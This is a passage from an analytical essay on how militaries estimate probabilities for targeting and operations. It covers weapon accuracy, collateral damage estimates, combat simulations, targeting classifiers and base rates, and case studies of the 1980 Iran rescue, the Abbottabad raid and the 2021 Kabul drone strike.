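The 2017 rules also do not cover action in defence of American or partner units under attack. The White House describes its 2025 campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen as self-defence, so the requirement of near certainty may never have applied to it. The Pentagon has acknowledged that it killed 153 civilians in three air strikes, according to CBS News, while the monitoring group Airwars estimates that at least 258 may have died. The Pentagon assessed the deaths it acknowledged as "more likely than not", a far lower standard of proof than near certainty.

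How certain officers can be about a target depends partly on having staff to check it. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders about cutting a programme to reduce civilian harm. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, asked to keep all 16 of its programme staff and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Hegseth cut the programme to a handful of people, though the Pentagon may now partly revive it. Because the law requires the certainty that is reasonably achievable, a military that cuts its means of checking targets could claim that less certainty is achievable. The duty to maintain an effective intelligence system should rule out that excuse. But that duty falls on commanders, and none of those Hegseth polled chose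 to abolish the programme.

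## How the numbers are calculated and where the calculations fail

Staff who check a target rely on numbers from several sources. Engineers use trials to estimate how likely a bomb is to hit, and planners use tables to estimate how many civilians it may kill. Simulations estimate the odds that a whole operation will succeed. Classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, score how closely a vehicle or person resembles known targets. Some of these numbers are much easier to check than others.

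### Weapon tests

Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by firing it repeatedly at a known point and recording how far away each shot lands. They often summarise the results as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point that contains half of the shots. If the shots scatter equally in every direction and follow the usual bell curve, then:

P(landing within distance R) = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

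A bomb with a CEP of 10 metres lands within 5 metres of its aim point 16% of the time, within 10 metres half the time, and within 20 metres 94% of the time. To get a probability of kill, engineers combine these figures with the chance that the fuze works and the damage a blast at each distance does to a given kind of target.

The result is the chance that one weapon, released in conditions like those of the trials, destroys a target of that kind at the aim point. It covers only the hit and its physical effect. Engineers can check it by firing more shots, though guided weapons are expensive and samples are often small. A weapon that works 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing twenty trials in a row, so a perfect record over twenty shots can't rule out a failure rate of one in seven.

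Hit probabilities are also built into software, and users may not know where they came from. In *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model* (2012), Daniels and Petty found that VR-Forces, a commercial combat simulator, took its default figures for the gun of the Soviet-designed T-72 tank from the table for the American Abrams.

### Collateral damage estimates

A collateral damage estimate is the number of civilians that an attack is likely to kill or injure. Analysts use weapon trials to determine how far blast and fragments remain dangerous, and draw a circle of that radius around the aim point. They identify the buildings inside the circle and look up how many people usually occupy buildings of each type by day or by night. Then they multiply the number of people by the share they expect the weapon to harm.

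Suppose the circle contains one house of 200 square metres and the table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, or six people in the house. If the analysts expect half of those inside to die, the estimate is three deaths. But if the family has taken in relatives from a bombed district and 30 people are asleep there, the same method with the right occupancy gives 15. The error comes from the occupancy figure, so better data on the bomb would not have reduced it.

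Such an estimate usually assumes that the weapon works as designed and that people live as they did when somebody compiled the table. War empties some neighbourhoods and crowds others, and drone video shows people in the street but not those indoors.

A military can check its estimates by comparing them with the deaths from many strikes, but this requires investigators on the ground and agreement about who was a civilian. The Pentagon's and Airwars' figures for civilian deaths in the 2025 Yemen campaign differ by more than a hundred. A military that undercounts the dead will think its estimates are better than they are, because some estimates that were too low will appear correct.

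### Running a plan many times

A course of action is one candidate plan for an operation. To evaluate it by simulation, a program needs a map, the units on both sides, their positions and orders, and tables of hit probabilities. For each shot with a hit probability of 0.3, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a hit if the number is below 0.3. It removes the losses, moves the survivors, and continues until the battle ends. It then repeats the battle with the same forces and new random numbers. If the attackers hold a bridge at the end of 720 of 1,000 runs, the program reports a 72% chance of success.

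With 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it is less than one. This margin covers only chance variation in the random draws. If the hit table is wrong, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

The 72% is therefore how often the model's rules produce a win from these inputs. It is a sound estimate for a real battle only if the model has proved well calibrated against real battles.

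Some models do not include chance, so an analyst can learn whether a plan wins in the model but not how often. The Concepts Evaluation Model, which the US Army used from the early 1970s to study whole campaigns, gave a single outcome for any situation. In *A stochastic version of the concepts evaluation model (CEM)*, Johnson, Isensee and Allison (1995) describe a version that added random variation.

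### Two recent prototypes

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool for small-unit leaders that Corbett is developing at the US Army Cyber Institute. The tool copies a plan from map software that soldiers already use into a simulator with realistic terrain. Corbett tried it with one squad of about ten soldiers against another in Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. The tool could replay a planned route, which might help a leader estimate how long the march will take and at what range shooting will start. But the simulated soldiers could not take cover in buildings, and the trial had no vehicles, artillery or drones.

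Corbett also tried to make the program find its own plans through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and increasingly uses those that earn more points. Destroying the enemy squad added 5 points and losing the friendly squad subtracted 5, while individual deaths and moving closer to the enemy changed the score by smaller amounts. He trained five versions, each in under four hours. None learned to win, and the version with the highest average score, 8.66, killed nobody.

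Corbett thinks the training settled too early on routes that were better than similar routes but not the best available. The scoring may also have contributed. Each move towards the enemy earned 0.002 points, which could add up to 10 over an attempt of 5,000 steps, twice the reward for destroying the enemy. He now plans to start the training from the leader's own plan, but has not tested this. He has not yet tested the tool with users or compared its results with real fights.

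*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish program that works on a larger scale. It looks for the best places to station up to 16 platoons against an enemy battalion advancing near Norrtälje in central Sweden. Sixteen platoons and 14 possible locations allow more than 10^18 arrangements. The program starts with 256 of them, keeps the best and modifies them. For ten platoons, it needs to test only about 4,500 arrangements. A search takes about eight minutes.

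When opposing platoons meet, the program looks up their losses in tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. The losses depend on the ratio of strengths and the type of attack and defence. The program ignores terrain and weather. Schubert and colleagues found that seven well-placed platoons were enough to stop an advance by 16 enemy platoons. The best arrangement put five of the seven in one place. The enemy platoons follow fixed routes, so they cannot go around this concentration. A real commander who spotted it might well do so, and seven platoons might then be too few.

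The researchers repeated some searches 100 times, but the variation between runs shows how reliably the search finds a good arrangement, not how luck might change a battle. They did not compare the program's predictions with real battles, and neither they nor Corbett reports how often a given plan wins. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* that secrecy and commercial restrictions still limit public evaluations of complete systems. Armed forces may hold better evidence that outsiders cannot judge.

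### Checking combat models against real battles

Analysts have rarely checked combat models by giving them the starting conditions of a past battle and comparing the results with what happened. The Dupuy Institute's *Other Validation Data Bases* (2019) lists only three major attempts besides the institute's own work and an Army study of the Ardennes. One supposedly tested a model against the German invasion of France in 1940, but the writer has never seen a report of it and suspects that none exists. Another used the fighting on the Golan Heights in 1973, but tested only the movement of units and took the losses from the actual battle. The institute builds historical databases for such tests, so it has an interest in finding that others have done too few.

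The Army's study used the Concepts Evaluation Model to simulate the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls this one of the few real validations outside the institute's work. The analysts ran a randomized version of the model 16 times. At the height of the German advance, the simulated front bulged much as the real one had. But over the whole campaign, the model produced about 44% more German casualties than the records show and almost twice as many German tank losses. The analysts suspected that real attackers move more cautiously than attackers do under the model's rules. They had also given the model the actual arrival dates of reinforcements, which a planner in December 1944 would have had to guess.

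Some analysts object to all such tests because history supplies only one outcome, which may have been a fluke. The Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (2019) replies that a campaign lasting weeks contains hundreds of battles. This is a good answer for average losses and rates of advance, but it is less convincing for the odds of victory. Battles within one campaign share commanders, weather and supply problems, so hundreds of them may provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate wars.

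Analysts have also tested the equations that many models use to calculate losses. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published them during the First World War. Under his square law, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents. Under his linear law, the rate is proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality until the smaller force is wiped out, the larger force loses about 270 soldiers under the square law and 1,000 under the linear law.

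*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concludes that neither law fits the Ardennes data. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) adds daily records from the 1943 battle of Kursk and finds that none of the basic laws fits well or consistently does better than the others. With suitable coefficients, the laws gave about the same result for these battles. But they can diverge widely when a planner changes the size of a force, as the example above shows, so a reasonable fit to past data is weak support for a prediction about a new plan.

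Another test used the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank battle of February 1991. Daniels and Petty recreated two of its actions, in which American cavalry destroyed 69 Iraqi tanks and fighting vehicles without losing a vehicle. They entered the starting positions, routes, weapons and sandstorm visibility into the model, but the simulated Iraqis still inflicted far more losses than the real ones had. The model matched the historical result only after they cut the hit probabilities of the Iraqi fighting vehicles' guns to 25% of their original values, and those of the tanks' guns to 10%. They acknowledge that their only justification for these cuts was to reproduce that result.

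Several of the simulator's developers blamed poor Iraqi motivation, training and leadership, for which the software had no setting. Other models let analysts adjust for these factors. The Dupuy Institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (2019) describes a test in which a model wrongly predicted that the Egyptians would win a night battle at Bir Gifgafa. When analysts multiplied Israeli effectiveness by 3.5, the model predicted an Israeli win, but its figures for Israeli casualties and distance advanced were still far off. The institute considers the multiplier reasonable given past Israeli performance. A planner facing an army that has not fought for decades has no such record for choosing a multiplier, and the choice can change which side the model predicts will win.

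Simulation results also depend on how troops are assumed to behave in the field. In a dissertation published by RAND, an American research organisation, the author ran the JCATS simulation 300 times, using its default settings in some runs and behaviour recorded at the National Training Center in others. The change had a statistically significant effect on every outcome measured, including the ratio of losses between the two sides. The training-centre data are probably closer to combat than the defaults, but troops may behave differently under real fire.

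### Classifiers and the base rate

Targeting systems such as the American Maven and the Israeli Lavender rely partly on classifiers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifiers' inputs can include video, thermal images, radar, phone calls and social-media posts. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, for instance as "tank" or "truck". The classifier then produces a score for each new case, often between 0 and 1.

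A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the classifier's scores are calibrated. To check this, testers take labelled cases that the classifier has never seen, count how many of those with scores near 0.9 are tanks, and do the same for other scores. Someone can often inspect a vehicle to confirm what it is, but it is much harder to establish whether a person was a combatant. If the labels come from analysts' guesses, the test measures only how well the software agrees with the analysts.

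Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags if combatants are rare. In a hypothetical region of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 are combatants. A system finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 combatants and 9,900 civilians, so only about 48% of the people it flags are combatants. An officer who hears only the 90% and 1% figures could easily assume that a flagged person is almost certainly a combatant.

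The result changes with the base rate, even though the system stays the same:

| Combatants among 1,000,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a combatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In the middle row, the system classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. A higher cut-off would make the flags more reliable. If it reduced the share of combatants found to 60% and the share of civilians flagged to 0.1%, the system would flag 6,000 combatants and 990 civilians, so 86% of the people flagged would be combatants. However, it would miss 4,000 combatants instead of 1,000.

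### Errors that every attempt shares

Checking everyone the first system flagged with a second system would also help if the two systems' errors were independent. With the same error rates, the second system would flag 8,100 combatants and 99 civilians, so a person flagged twice would be a combatant 99% of the time. But if both systems use the same phone records, both may wrongly flag a civilian who bought a fighter's old phone. In the worst case, the second system flags the same people as the first, and the chance that a person flagged twice is a combatant remains 48%.

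Weapons and aircraft can fail together from the same cause. Two bombs with the same wrong coordinates will both miss, and helicopters flying together can all fly into the same dust, as happened on the American mission to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980. Spare weapons and aircraft protect much less against a shared cause than against separate faults.

Uncertainty about a weapon's true hit rate has the same effect. If each shot has a known 50% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, four shots give a 94% chance of at least one hit. If the weapon is new and its hit rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the first shot still has a 50% chance of hitting. But the chance of at least one hit in four falls to 80%, because if the hit rate is low, it is low for all four shots.

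Keevers, in *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty*, works out when a ship in this position should stop firing. Let the value of destroying the target be r times the cost of a shot. If all hit rates are considered equally likely at first, as above, the estimated chance of a hit after n misses in a row is 1/(n + 2), and another shot is worth taking only if r/(n + 2) exceeds 1. If r is 4, the ship should stop after two misses. A captain who keeps using the original estimate of 50% will never see a reason to stop. When there are several similar targets, the ship should keep firing at the first for longer, because what the crew learns about the gun also helps with the rest. Keevers assumes that the crew sees at once whether each shot has hit, but a commander striking a hidden target may not be able to see this.

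### Scores in new conditions

A classifier can also lose its calibration when conditions differ from those in its training data, even if only the base rate changes. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and 90% of the people who score 0.9 are combatants. Because the two groups are the same size, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by 9. In a population where one person in a hundred is a combatant, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. A score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 99, which is a chance of about 8%.

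Analysts can correct for this if they know the new base rate and the signs that someone is a combatant still mean the same thing, but often their meaning changes too. Frequent changes of address might distinguish fighters from their neighbours in a quiet month, but after an evacuation order everyone moves. Snow can hide the outlines that a program learned from summer photographs. The software will usually keep producing scores, and a score of 0.9 will look the same even if it has become less reliable.

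To find the new error rate, testers need new cases with reliable labels from the place where the system is now used. These are hardest to obtain in the first days of a campaign. Strikes can supply some, but only if someone later establishes who was struck, and only for people the system flagged, not for combatants it missed.

### Morale, deception and an enemy who adapts

The 73 Easting test showed how wrong a model's results can be when it leaves out the quality of the troops. Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018), in *Will to Fight*, found that most military games and simulations ignore soldiers' willingness to fight or include only minor substitutes for it. When they added willingness to fight to their own simulations, the outcomes always changed, sometimes a great deal. These results show that it matters in a model, but not that they estimated the size of its effect correctly. According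 to *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption*, units in many wargames still carry out every order without hesitation.

Modellers can reply that they don't need to know morale exactly, because they can run the plan with several values and report the range of results. Suppose a plan wins 90% of runs if the defenders' morale is low, 70% if it is average and 35% if it is high. A commander whose decision threshold is 30% can attack without knowing their morale. One whose threshold is 60% now knows that the decision depends on morale, and can ask the intelligence staff to concentrate on it. Corbett wants his tool to show such ranges for different enemy routes and intentions, although he notes that the Army's command systems have no effective way to display them.

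A commander can get a single probability from a range only if somebody judges how likely each level of morale is, and the simulation has no data on that. The range also covers only the possibilities the modellers thought to include. Keevers warns that a plan can look safe in this kind of analysis because the recommended decision stays the same across many inputs, even though a plan that adapted to each hit or miss would do better.

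An enemy who adapts creates a different problem. Suppose the attack's chance of success were 90%, 70% or 35%, depending on which of three roads the enemy defended. The average of 65% would be a poor guide, because a defender who learned of the plan would choose the road where the attack succeeds only 35% of the time.

Deception is even harder to include as a range. A modeller can add a scenario in which some of the tanks in the photographs are decoys, but must guess how often the enemy uses them. Records of past strikes are a biased source for that guess, because a successful decoy is recorded as a destroyed tank if nobody inspects the wreckage.

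## What commanders were told and what they decided: Iran 1980, Abbottabad 2011, Kabul 2021

Planners can seldom check such estimates before an operation. Afterwards, declassified papers and public statements sometimes show what a staff told its commander, what he decided and what happened. Three American operations have such records: the attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980, the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, and a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians.

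### The odds of rescuing the hostages

In November 1979 Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On 15 November the CIA (1979) produced a memorandum on a possible rescue. Its writer told the reader, apparently President Jimmy Carter, that he deserved an explicit statement of the likelihood of success, and cited the Bay of Pigs, where the White House had misread the Joint Chiefs' estimate of a "fair" chance. The writer proposed a chart showing the odds of six rescue plans on each of five dates, so that the president could see what he would gain by waiting. But the sample entries, which only illustrated the format, ranged from "very low" to "medium-high", words as easy to misread as "fair".

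In an undated summary, which historians later published as the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Joint Task Force*, the military planners put the team's "mechanical capability" to complete the mission at 60–70% and Iran's capability to frustrate it at 15–30%. The summary gives no combined figure, but if the second range means the chance that Iran would stop a team that could otherwise finish, the overall chance of success was between 42% and 60%. The estimates assumed that the planners would find a drop-off point for the rescuers and a place to hide them in Tehran, neither of which they had found yet. They thought they could keep the operation secret for another two to six weeks.

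By April 1980 the plan, called Eagle Claw, was complete. Eight helicopters would fly about 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. According to the Defense Department's *Crisis in Iran*, transport planes would bring 118 troops and fuel for the helicopters to the site. The helicopters would then carry the troops towards Tehran.

Carter confirmed his decision to go ahead on 15 April. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance objected that 5 to 15 hostages would die, perhaps a third of them. He argued for waiting, because a Red Cross visitor had just found the hostages well and European allies were about to impose sanctions. Carter answered that the odds of a rescue would not improve with time and that the Americans would gradually lose the element of surprise.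 The minutes contain no figure for the chance of success and no agreement on what would count as success. If the rescuers had brought home forty hostages and lost a dozen, some people in the room would have called the mission a success, but Vance probably would not have.

### Why the planners sent eight helicopters

The mission needed six working helicopters to continue from Desert One. The management scientist Sam Savage uses it to teach people about averages. He assumes that each helicopter had a 75% chance of staying serviceable, and says that the planners sent eight because 75% of eight is six. But an average of six leaves a large chance of fewer than six. If the helicopters fail independently, the chance of having enough out of eight is the chance that none, one or two fail:

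P(at least 6 of 8) = 0.75⁸ + 8 × 0.75⁷ × 0.25 + 28 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25² = 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.31 = 0.68

The 8 and the 28 are the numbers of ways that one and two helicopters, respectively, can fail. The chance of having too few working helicopters was therefore 32%. It would have been 17% with nine helicopters and 8% with ten. A draft NATO teaching case, *Applied Probability and Simulation to Understand Risk in Operation Eagle Claw* (2012), uses 5% as an example of an acceptable risk. Meeting that limit would have required eleven helicopters on the same assumptions.

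Savage gives no source for the 75%, and the official inquiry contradicts his account of the planners' reasoning. Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway investigated the mission that summer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) explains that the planners had analyzed the risk using 18 months of data on the whole fleet of these helicopters, and the analysis seemed to support sending eight. The number had grown from four as intelligence called for a larger assault force and warmer weather reduced the weight each helicopter could lift.

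A more likely mistake was in the reliability figure. In an annex to the once-secret version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review, Holloway's group concluded that somebody had led the planners and the Joint Chiefs to believe that the risk of mechanical failure was lower than it was. If each helicopter has a 90% chance of staying usable instead of 75%, the chance that too few of the eight will remain usable falls from 32% to 4%. An officer who believed a figure like 90% could do the calculation correctly and still choose eight helicopters.

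Secrecy was the main reason for not adding more helicopters. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that he and the president agreed on 16 April to raise the number from seven to eight. They stopped there, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, because a larger force might lose the element of surprise. That risk was reasonable to weigh, but whether more helicopters were worth sending again depends on the reliability figure. If each helicopter is 75% reliable, sending ten instead of eight raises the chance of having enough from 68% to 92%. The extra two are then worth sending unless they add more than about a 26% chance that the Iranians discover the mission. At 90% reliability, they are not worth sending if they add a 4% or greater chance of discovery.

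Holloway's group thought that a planner free of such constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters, probably eleven, and up to twelve based on peacetime data. The Nimitz had room for a few more, and Desert One had enough fuel for ten. The group admitted that nobody could quantify the added risk of discovery, but concluded that the mission should have had more helicopters.

### The dust cloud and the three lost helicopters

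All eight helicopters left the Nimitz on the evening of 24 April. About two hours later, the crew of number 6 saw a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade, landed and abandoned the aircraft. The others then spent about two hours flying through two clouds of dust. They lost sight of one another, and number 5 turned back after essential instruments failed. Number 2 reached Desert One with a hydraulic failure that the crews could not repair there. That left five working helicopters, and the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter collided with a transport plane. The next day, Carter (1980) told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that eight Americans had died.

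The binomial calculation above assumes independent failures, but dust on a shared route can stop several helicopters at once. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of dust on the route. On a clear night each helicopter has an 85% chance of arriving fit to continue, and on a dusty night 45%. Averaged over both kinds of night, this is still 75%, but extra helicopters now help much less:

| Helicopters sent | Chance of too few, independent failures | Chance of too few, shared dust |
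|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 31% |
| 9 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 8% | 19% |
| 12 | 1% | 13% |

The dust figures are invented to show the effect. In the actual mission, dust contributed to only one of the three losses, and a ninth helicopter might have been enough. But the dust also delayed the whole force by as much as 85 minutes, and spare helicopters would have arrived just as late. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers thought this delay alone could have stopped the mission, because it left too little darkness for the next stage.

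In a reliability figure, a lost helicopter also counts as a broken one, although crews decided to give up two of the three. The pilot of number 5 was about 25 minutes from clear air when he turned back. He later said that he would probably have gone on if he had known this. With his helicopter, the mission could have continued. The crew of the leading transport plane knew that the weather at Desert One was clear, but the force was keeping radio silence. The crew of number 6 followed normal procedure when they abandoned their helicopter after a blade warning, but the warning was probably a false alarm. Crews had sent back 43 blades because of such warnings, and inspectors found no cracks in any. The manufacturer had also calculated that a cracked blade would hold for about 27 hours at 120 knots.

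The planners' weather annex also included a table of how often dust occurred by place and month. The pilots never heard of it, because the staff kept them apart from the forecasters to preserve secrecy, a concern that had also limited the number of helicopters. Holloway's group suggested that a plane sent ahead could have found the dust before the helicopters reached it. Carter's advisers had already agreed to postpone the mission day by day in bad weather, so an early report might have led them to wait for another night.

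The reviewers still judged that the decision to go ahead was justified and that the plan had "a good chance of success", another phrase without a number. They were all career officers reporting to the Joint Chiefs. CIA Director Stansfield Turner was unhappy with their report and wanted an outside commission, according to a note to the published *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Turner*.

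### How likely was it that bin Laden was there?

President Barack Obama thought about the failure in Iran when he faced a similar decision 31 years later. The CIA had followed a man it believed to be bin Laden's former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March 2011, Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden lived there. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports their answers, citing the journalist Mark Bowden. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or even 30%.

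Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information, and called the question fifty-fifty. After the raid, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55/45 situation", The Washington Times reported.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have reached a higher figure. They argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one, and illustrate this with two urns of marbles, one 40% red and the other 80% red. Suppose you win a prize by drawing a red marble, but must pick an urn without knowing which is which. You are equally likely to pick either, so your chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, someone who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the probability were 60%. Acting on a lower figure would give the 40% estimate more weight than the 80% estimate, which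 contradicts the belief that they are equally credible. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the figure is 67%.

The equally weighted average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that Obama gave the low estimates too much influence, or that he defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do with hard questions. They warn against lowering a probability out of caution. A president who fears the consequences of a mistaken raid should count them as a larger loss from failure and leave the odds alone, because lowering the odds too would count the same worry twice.

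The weights are still a matter of judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "Red Team", a group whose job was to doubt the evidence. Without it, the average is 78%. Some people thought the team leader had become too attached to his own theory, and excluding both estimates gives an average of 70%. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to choose the weights, since they know the evidence and one another better than a president does.

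An average is also suitable only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example of two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Averaging gives 35%, but each analyst lacks alarming evidence that the other has. If the two discoveries are independent evidence, the combined probability is about 84%. This was less of a problem at Abbottabad because, as Morell put it, "We are all looking at the same things." He thought people's estimates differed because of their past experience. His own included the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which had made him cautious.

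In *The Point Of Probabilities*, John Kay disputes this account of the president's words, using an argument from a book on uncertainty that he wrote with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. They think that when Obama called it a flip of the coin, he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not saying that the probability was 0.5. In their view, he was right not to treat his ignorance as a probability.

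Kay and King have the better case about what Obama meant. On *60 Minutes* he followed "55/45" by saying that nobody could be certain bin Laden was there, which suggests that he meant the numbers as a figure of speech. They also have a point about the estimates. When people who have seen the same evidence give answers from 30% to 95%, much of the spread reflects how suspicious or hopeful they are, and a calculated 69% can make their opinions look like a measurement.

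A president still has to judge the odds. Obama would presumably not have sent soldiers into Pakistan on a 5% chance, so he must have believed that the probability was well above that. Friedman and Zeckhauser's method makes that belief explicit without hiding the doubt, because they want analysts to give one probability and state separately how much new information might change it. A president who is told that the probability is 69%, and that more weeks of watching would probably not change it much, knows the odds and has a reason not to wait. He should still ask why the Red Team disagreed, because an average does not explain the disagreement.

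### Raid or bombing

All of these figures estimated the chance that bin Laden was in the compound. Even if he was there, the raid could fail, because the soldiers had to cross Pakistan undetected, get inside and find him. Obama's advisers also considered bombing the compound, which would have put far fewer Americans at risk. But bombs would have killed the women and children living there whether or not bin Laden was present, and might have left no body to identify. Soldiers could check who the man was before shooting him and leave if bin Laden was not there, though they might have had to fight the Pakistani army to get out.

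So the same probability of presence could support one plan and not the other. The table uses the threshold formula from Dora Farms with invented values:

| | Raid | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (B) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from failure (L) | 5 | 3 |
| Harm either way (C) | 1 | 4 |
| Decision threshold | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Chance of success if he is there | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Overall chance if presence is 55% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
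| Overall chance if presence is 69% | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Bombing has the better chance of success in both cases, but at 55% it falls just short of its threshold, while the raid is comfortably above its own. With these values, the dispute between 55% and 69% matters to a president considering bombing but hardly to one considering a raid. Bombing would be even less attractive if uncertainty about the body reduced the value of success.

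Obama explained his decision mostly in terms of the stakes. He told *60 Minutes* that the country had spent "enormous blood and treasure" fighting al Qaeda since 2001, and that a good chance of badly disabling it was worth the political risk and the risk to the soldiers. That reasoning depended on a separate estimate of what bin Laden's death would achieve, which none of the percentages from March covered.

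During the raid, one of the two assault helicopters crashed in the compound without seriously hurting anyone. The team killed bin Laden, and a reserve helicopter took part of the team out.

### The strike in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. Commanders expected the group to attack again. Three days later, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a house. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

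No official has published a probability for this strike. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters on 17 September that his forces had acted on "reasonable certainty", a lower standard than the near certainty that American policy has usually required outside war zones. He said the command had more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and that several reports mentioned a white Corolla. By his account, the car had stopped at a building that analysts associated with the group, and the crew had watched men load it and thought the cargo was explosives. By then, a *New York Times* investigation had found security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water at his office to take home.

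White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so reports of one could not identify a particular car without much stronger evidence. The drone crew's observations were weaker evidence than they seemed, because an aid worker's day also consists of stops, passengers and containers. A running total of suspicious signs would hide this weakness. Suppose the chance that a given car carries the bomb starts at one in a thousand. If the crew sees ten things that are each twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, the odds double ten times and the chance rises to about 51%. If each sighting is just as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, the chance stays at one in a thousand. The estimate therefore depends on how carefully the crew considers the innocent explanation, which people who already expect a bomber tend to neglect.

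The same thing happened after the strike, when officers saw a second, larger explosion and took it as proof that the car had carried a bomb. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous" on 1 September. Investigators later thought that a gas cylinder in the courtyard was a more likely cause of the second explosion. On 17 September McKenzie acknowledged that the strike was a mistake and that Ahmadi probably had no connection with Islamic State.

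The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported on the strike in November. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He concluded that the strike did not violate the law of war and called it an "honest mistake". He found that a child was visible in the drone video about two minutes before the launch, although he thought viewers could easily miss the child unless they were looking for one. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the main interpretation, much as the Red Team had done before the Abbottabad raid.

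Said's legal finding follows the reasonable commander standard. The threat was real, and a bomb at the airport could have killed dozens of people, so the simple betting rule would permit a strike on quite weak evidence. If a bomb would have killed fifty people and a mistaken strike ten, the required certainty is 10/(50 + 10), or about 17%. But the crew had more time than soldiers at a checkpoint, who have seconds to decide. They watched the car for most of a day and spent much of that time collecting details that fitted the same mistaken story.

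### How little one outcome reveals about an estimate

Bin Laden's presence at Abbottabad is only modest evidence that the CIA team leader's estimate was better than the Red Team's. The team leader had put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the Red Team had put it at 40%, so his presence favours the team leader's estimate by a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally reliable should now give the team leader's a weight of about 70%.

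We can learn somewhat more from the failure in Iran. A shortage of helicopters was eight times as likely if each had a 75% chance of staying serviceable as if each had a 90% chance. But the reviewers' fleet data and inspection records are better evidence of reliability than the result of one flight, especially since better-informed crews might have brought a sixth working helicopter to Desert One. For Kabul, nobody published an estimate that could be checked against the result, and even well-calibrated estimates of 90% would be consistent with a single error.

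These three operations are also a biased sample because they are all famous. The Abbottabad raid killed the most wanted man in the world, the Iran rescue mission ended in a public disaster, and journalists found out what had happened in Kabul. A mistake like the one in Kabul might have stayed in the files as a success if it had happened in a remote village. The sample also leaves out raids that a president turned down because the odds looked poor, and nobody may ever learn whether the target was there. Famous cases can therefore make officials look more reckless, or daring look wiser, than a complete record would.

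If one of the helicopters at Abbottabad had crashed with everyone aboard, historians would probably quote "55/45" as evidence that Obama had gambled, even though the intelligence would have been the same. To learn whether officials are well calibrated, researchers have to collect hundreds of estimates before anyone knows the outcomes, and those who have done so have generally found the officials overconfident.

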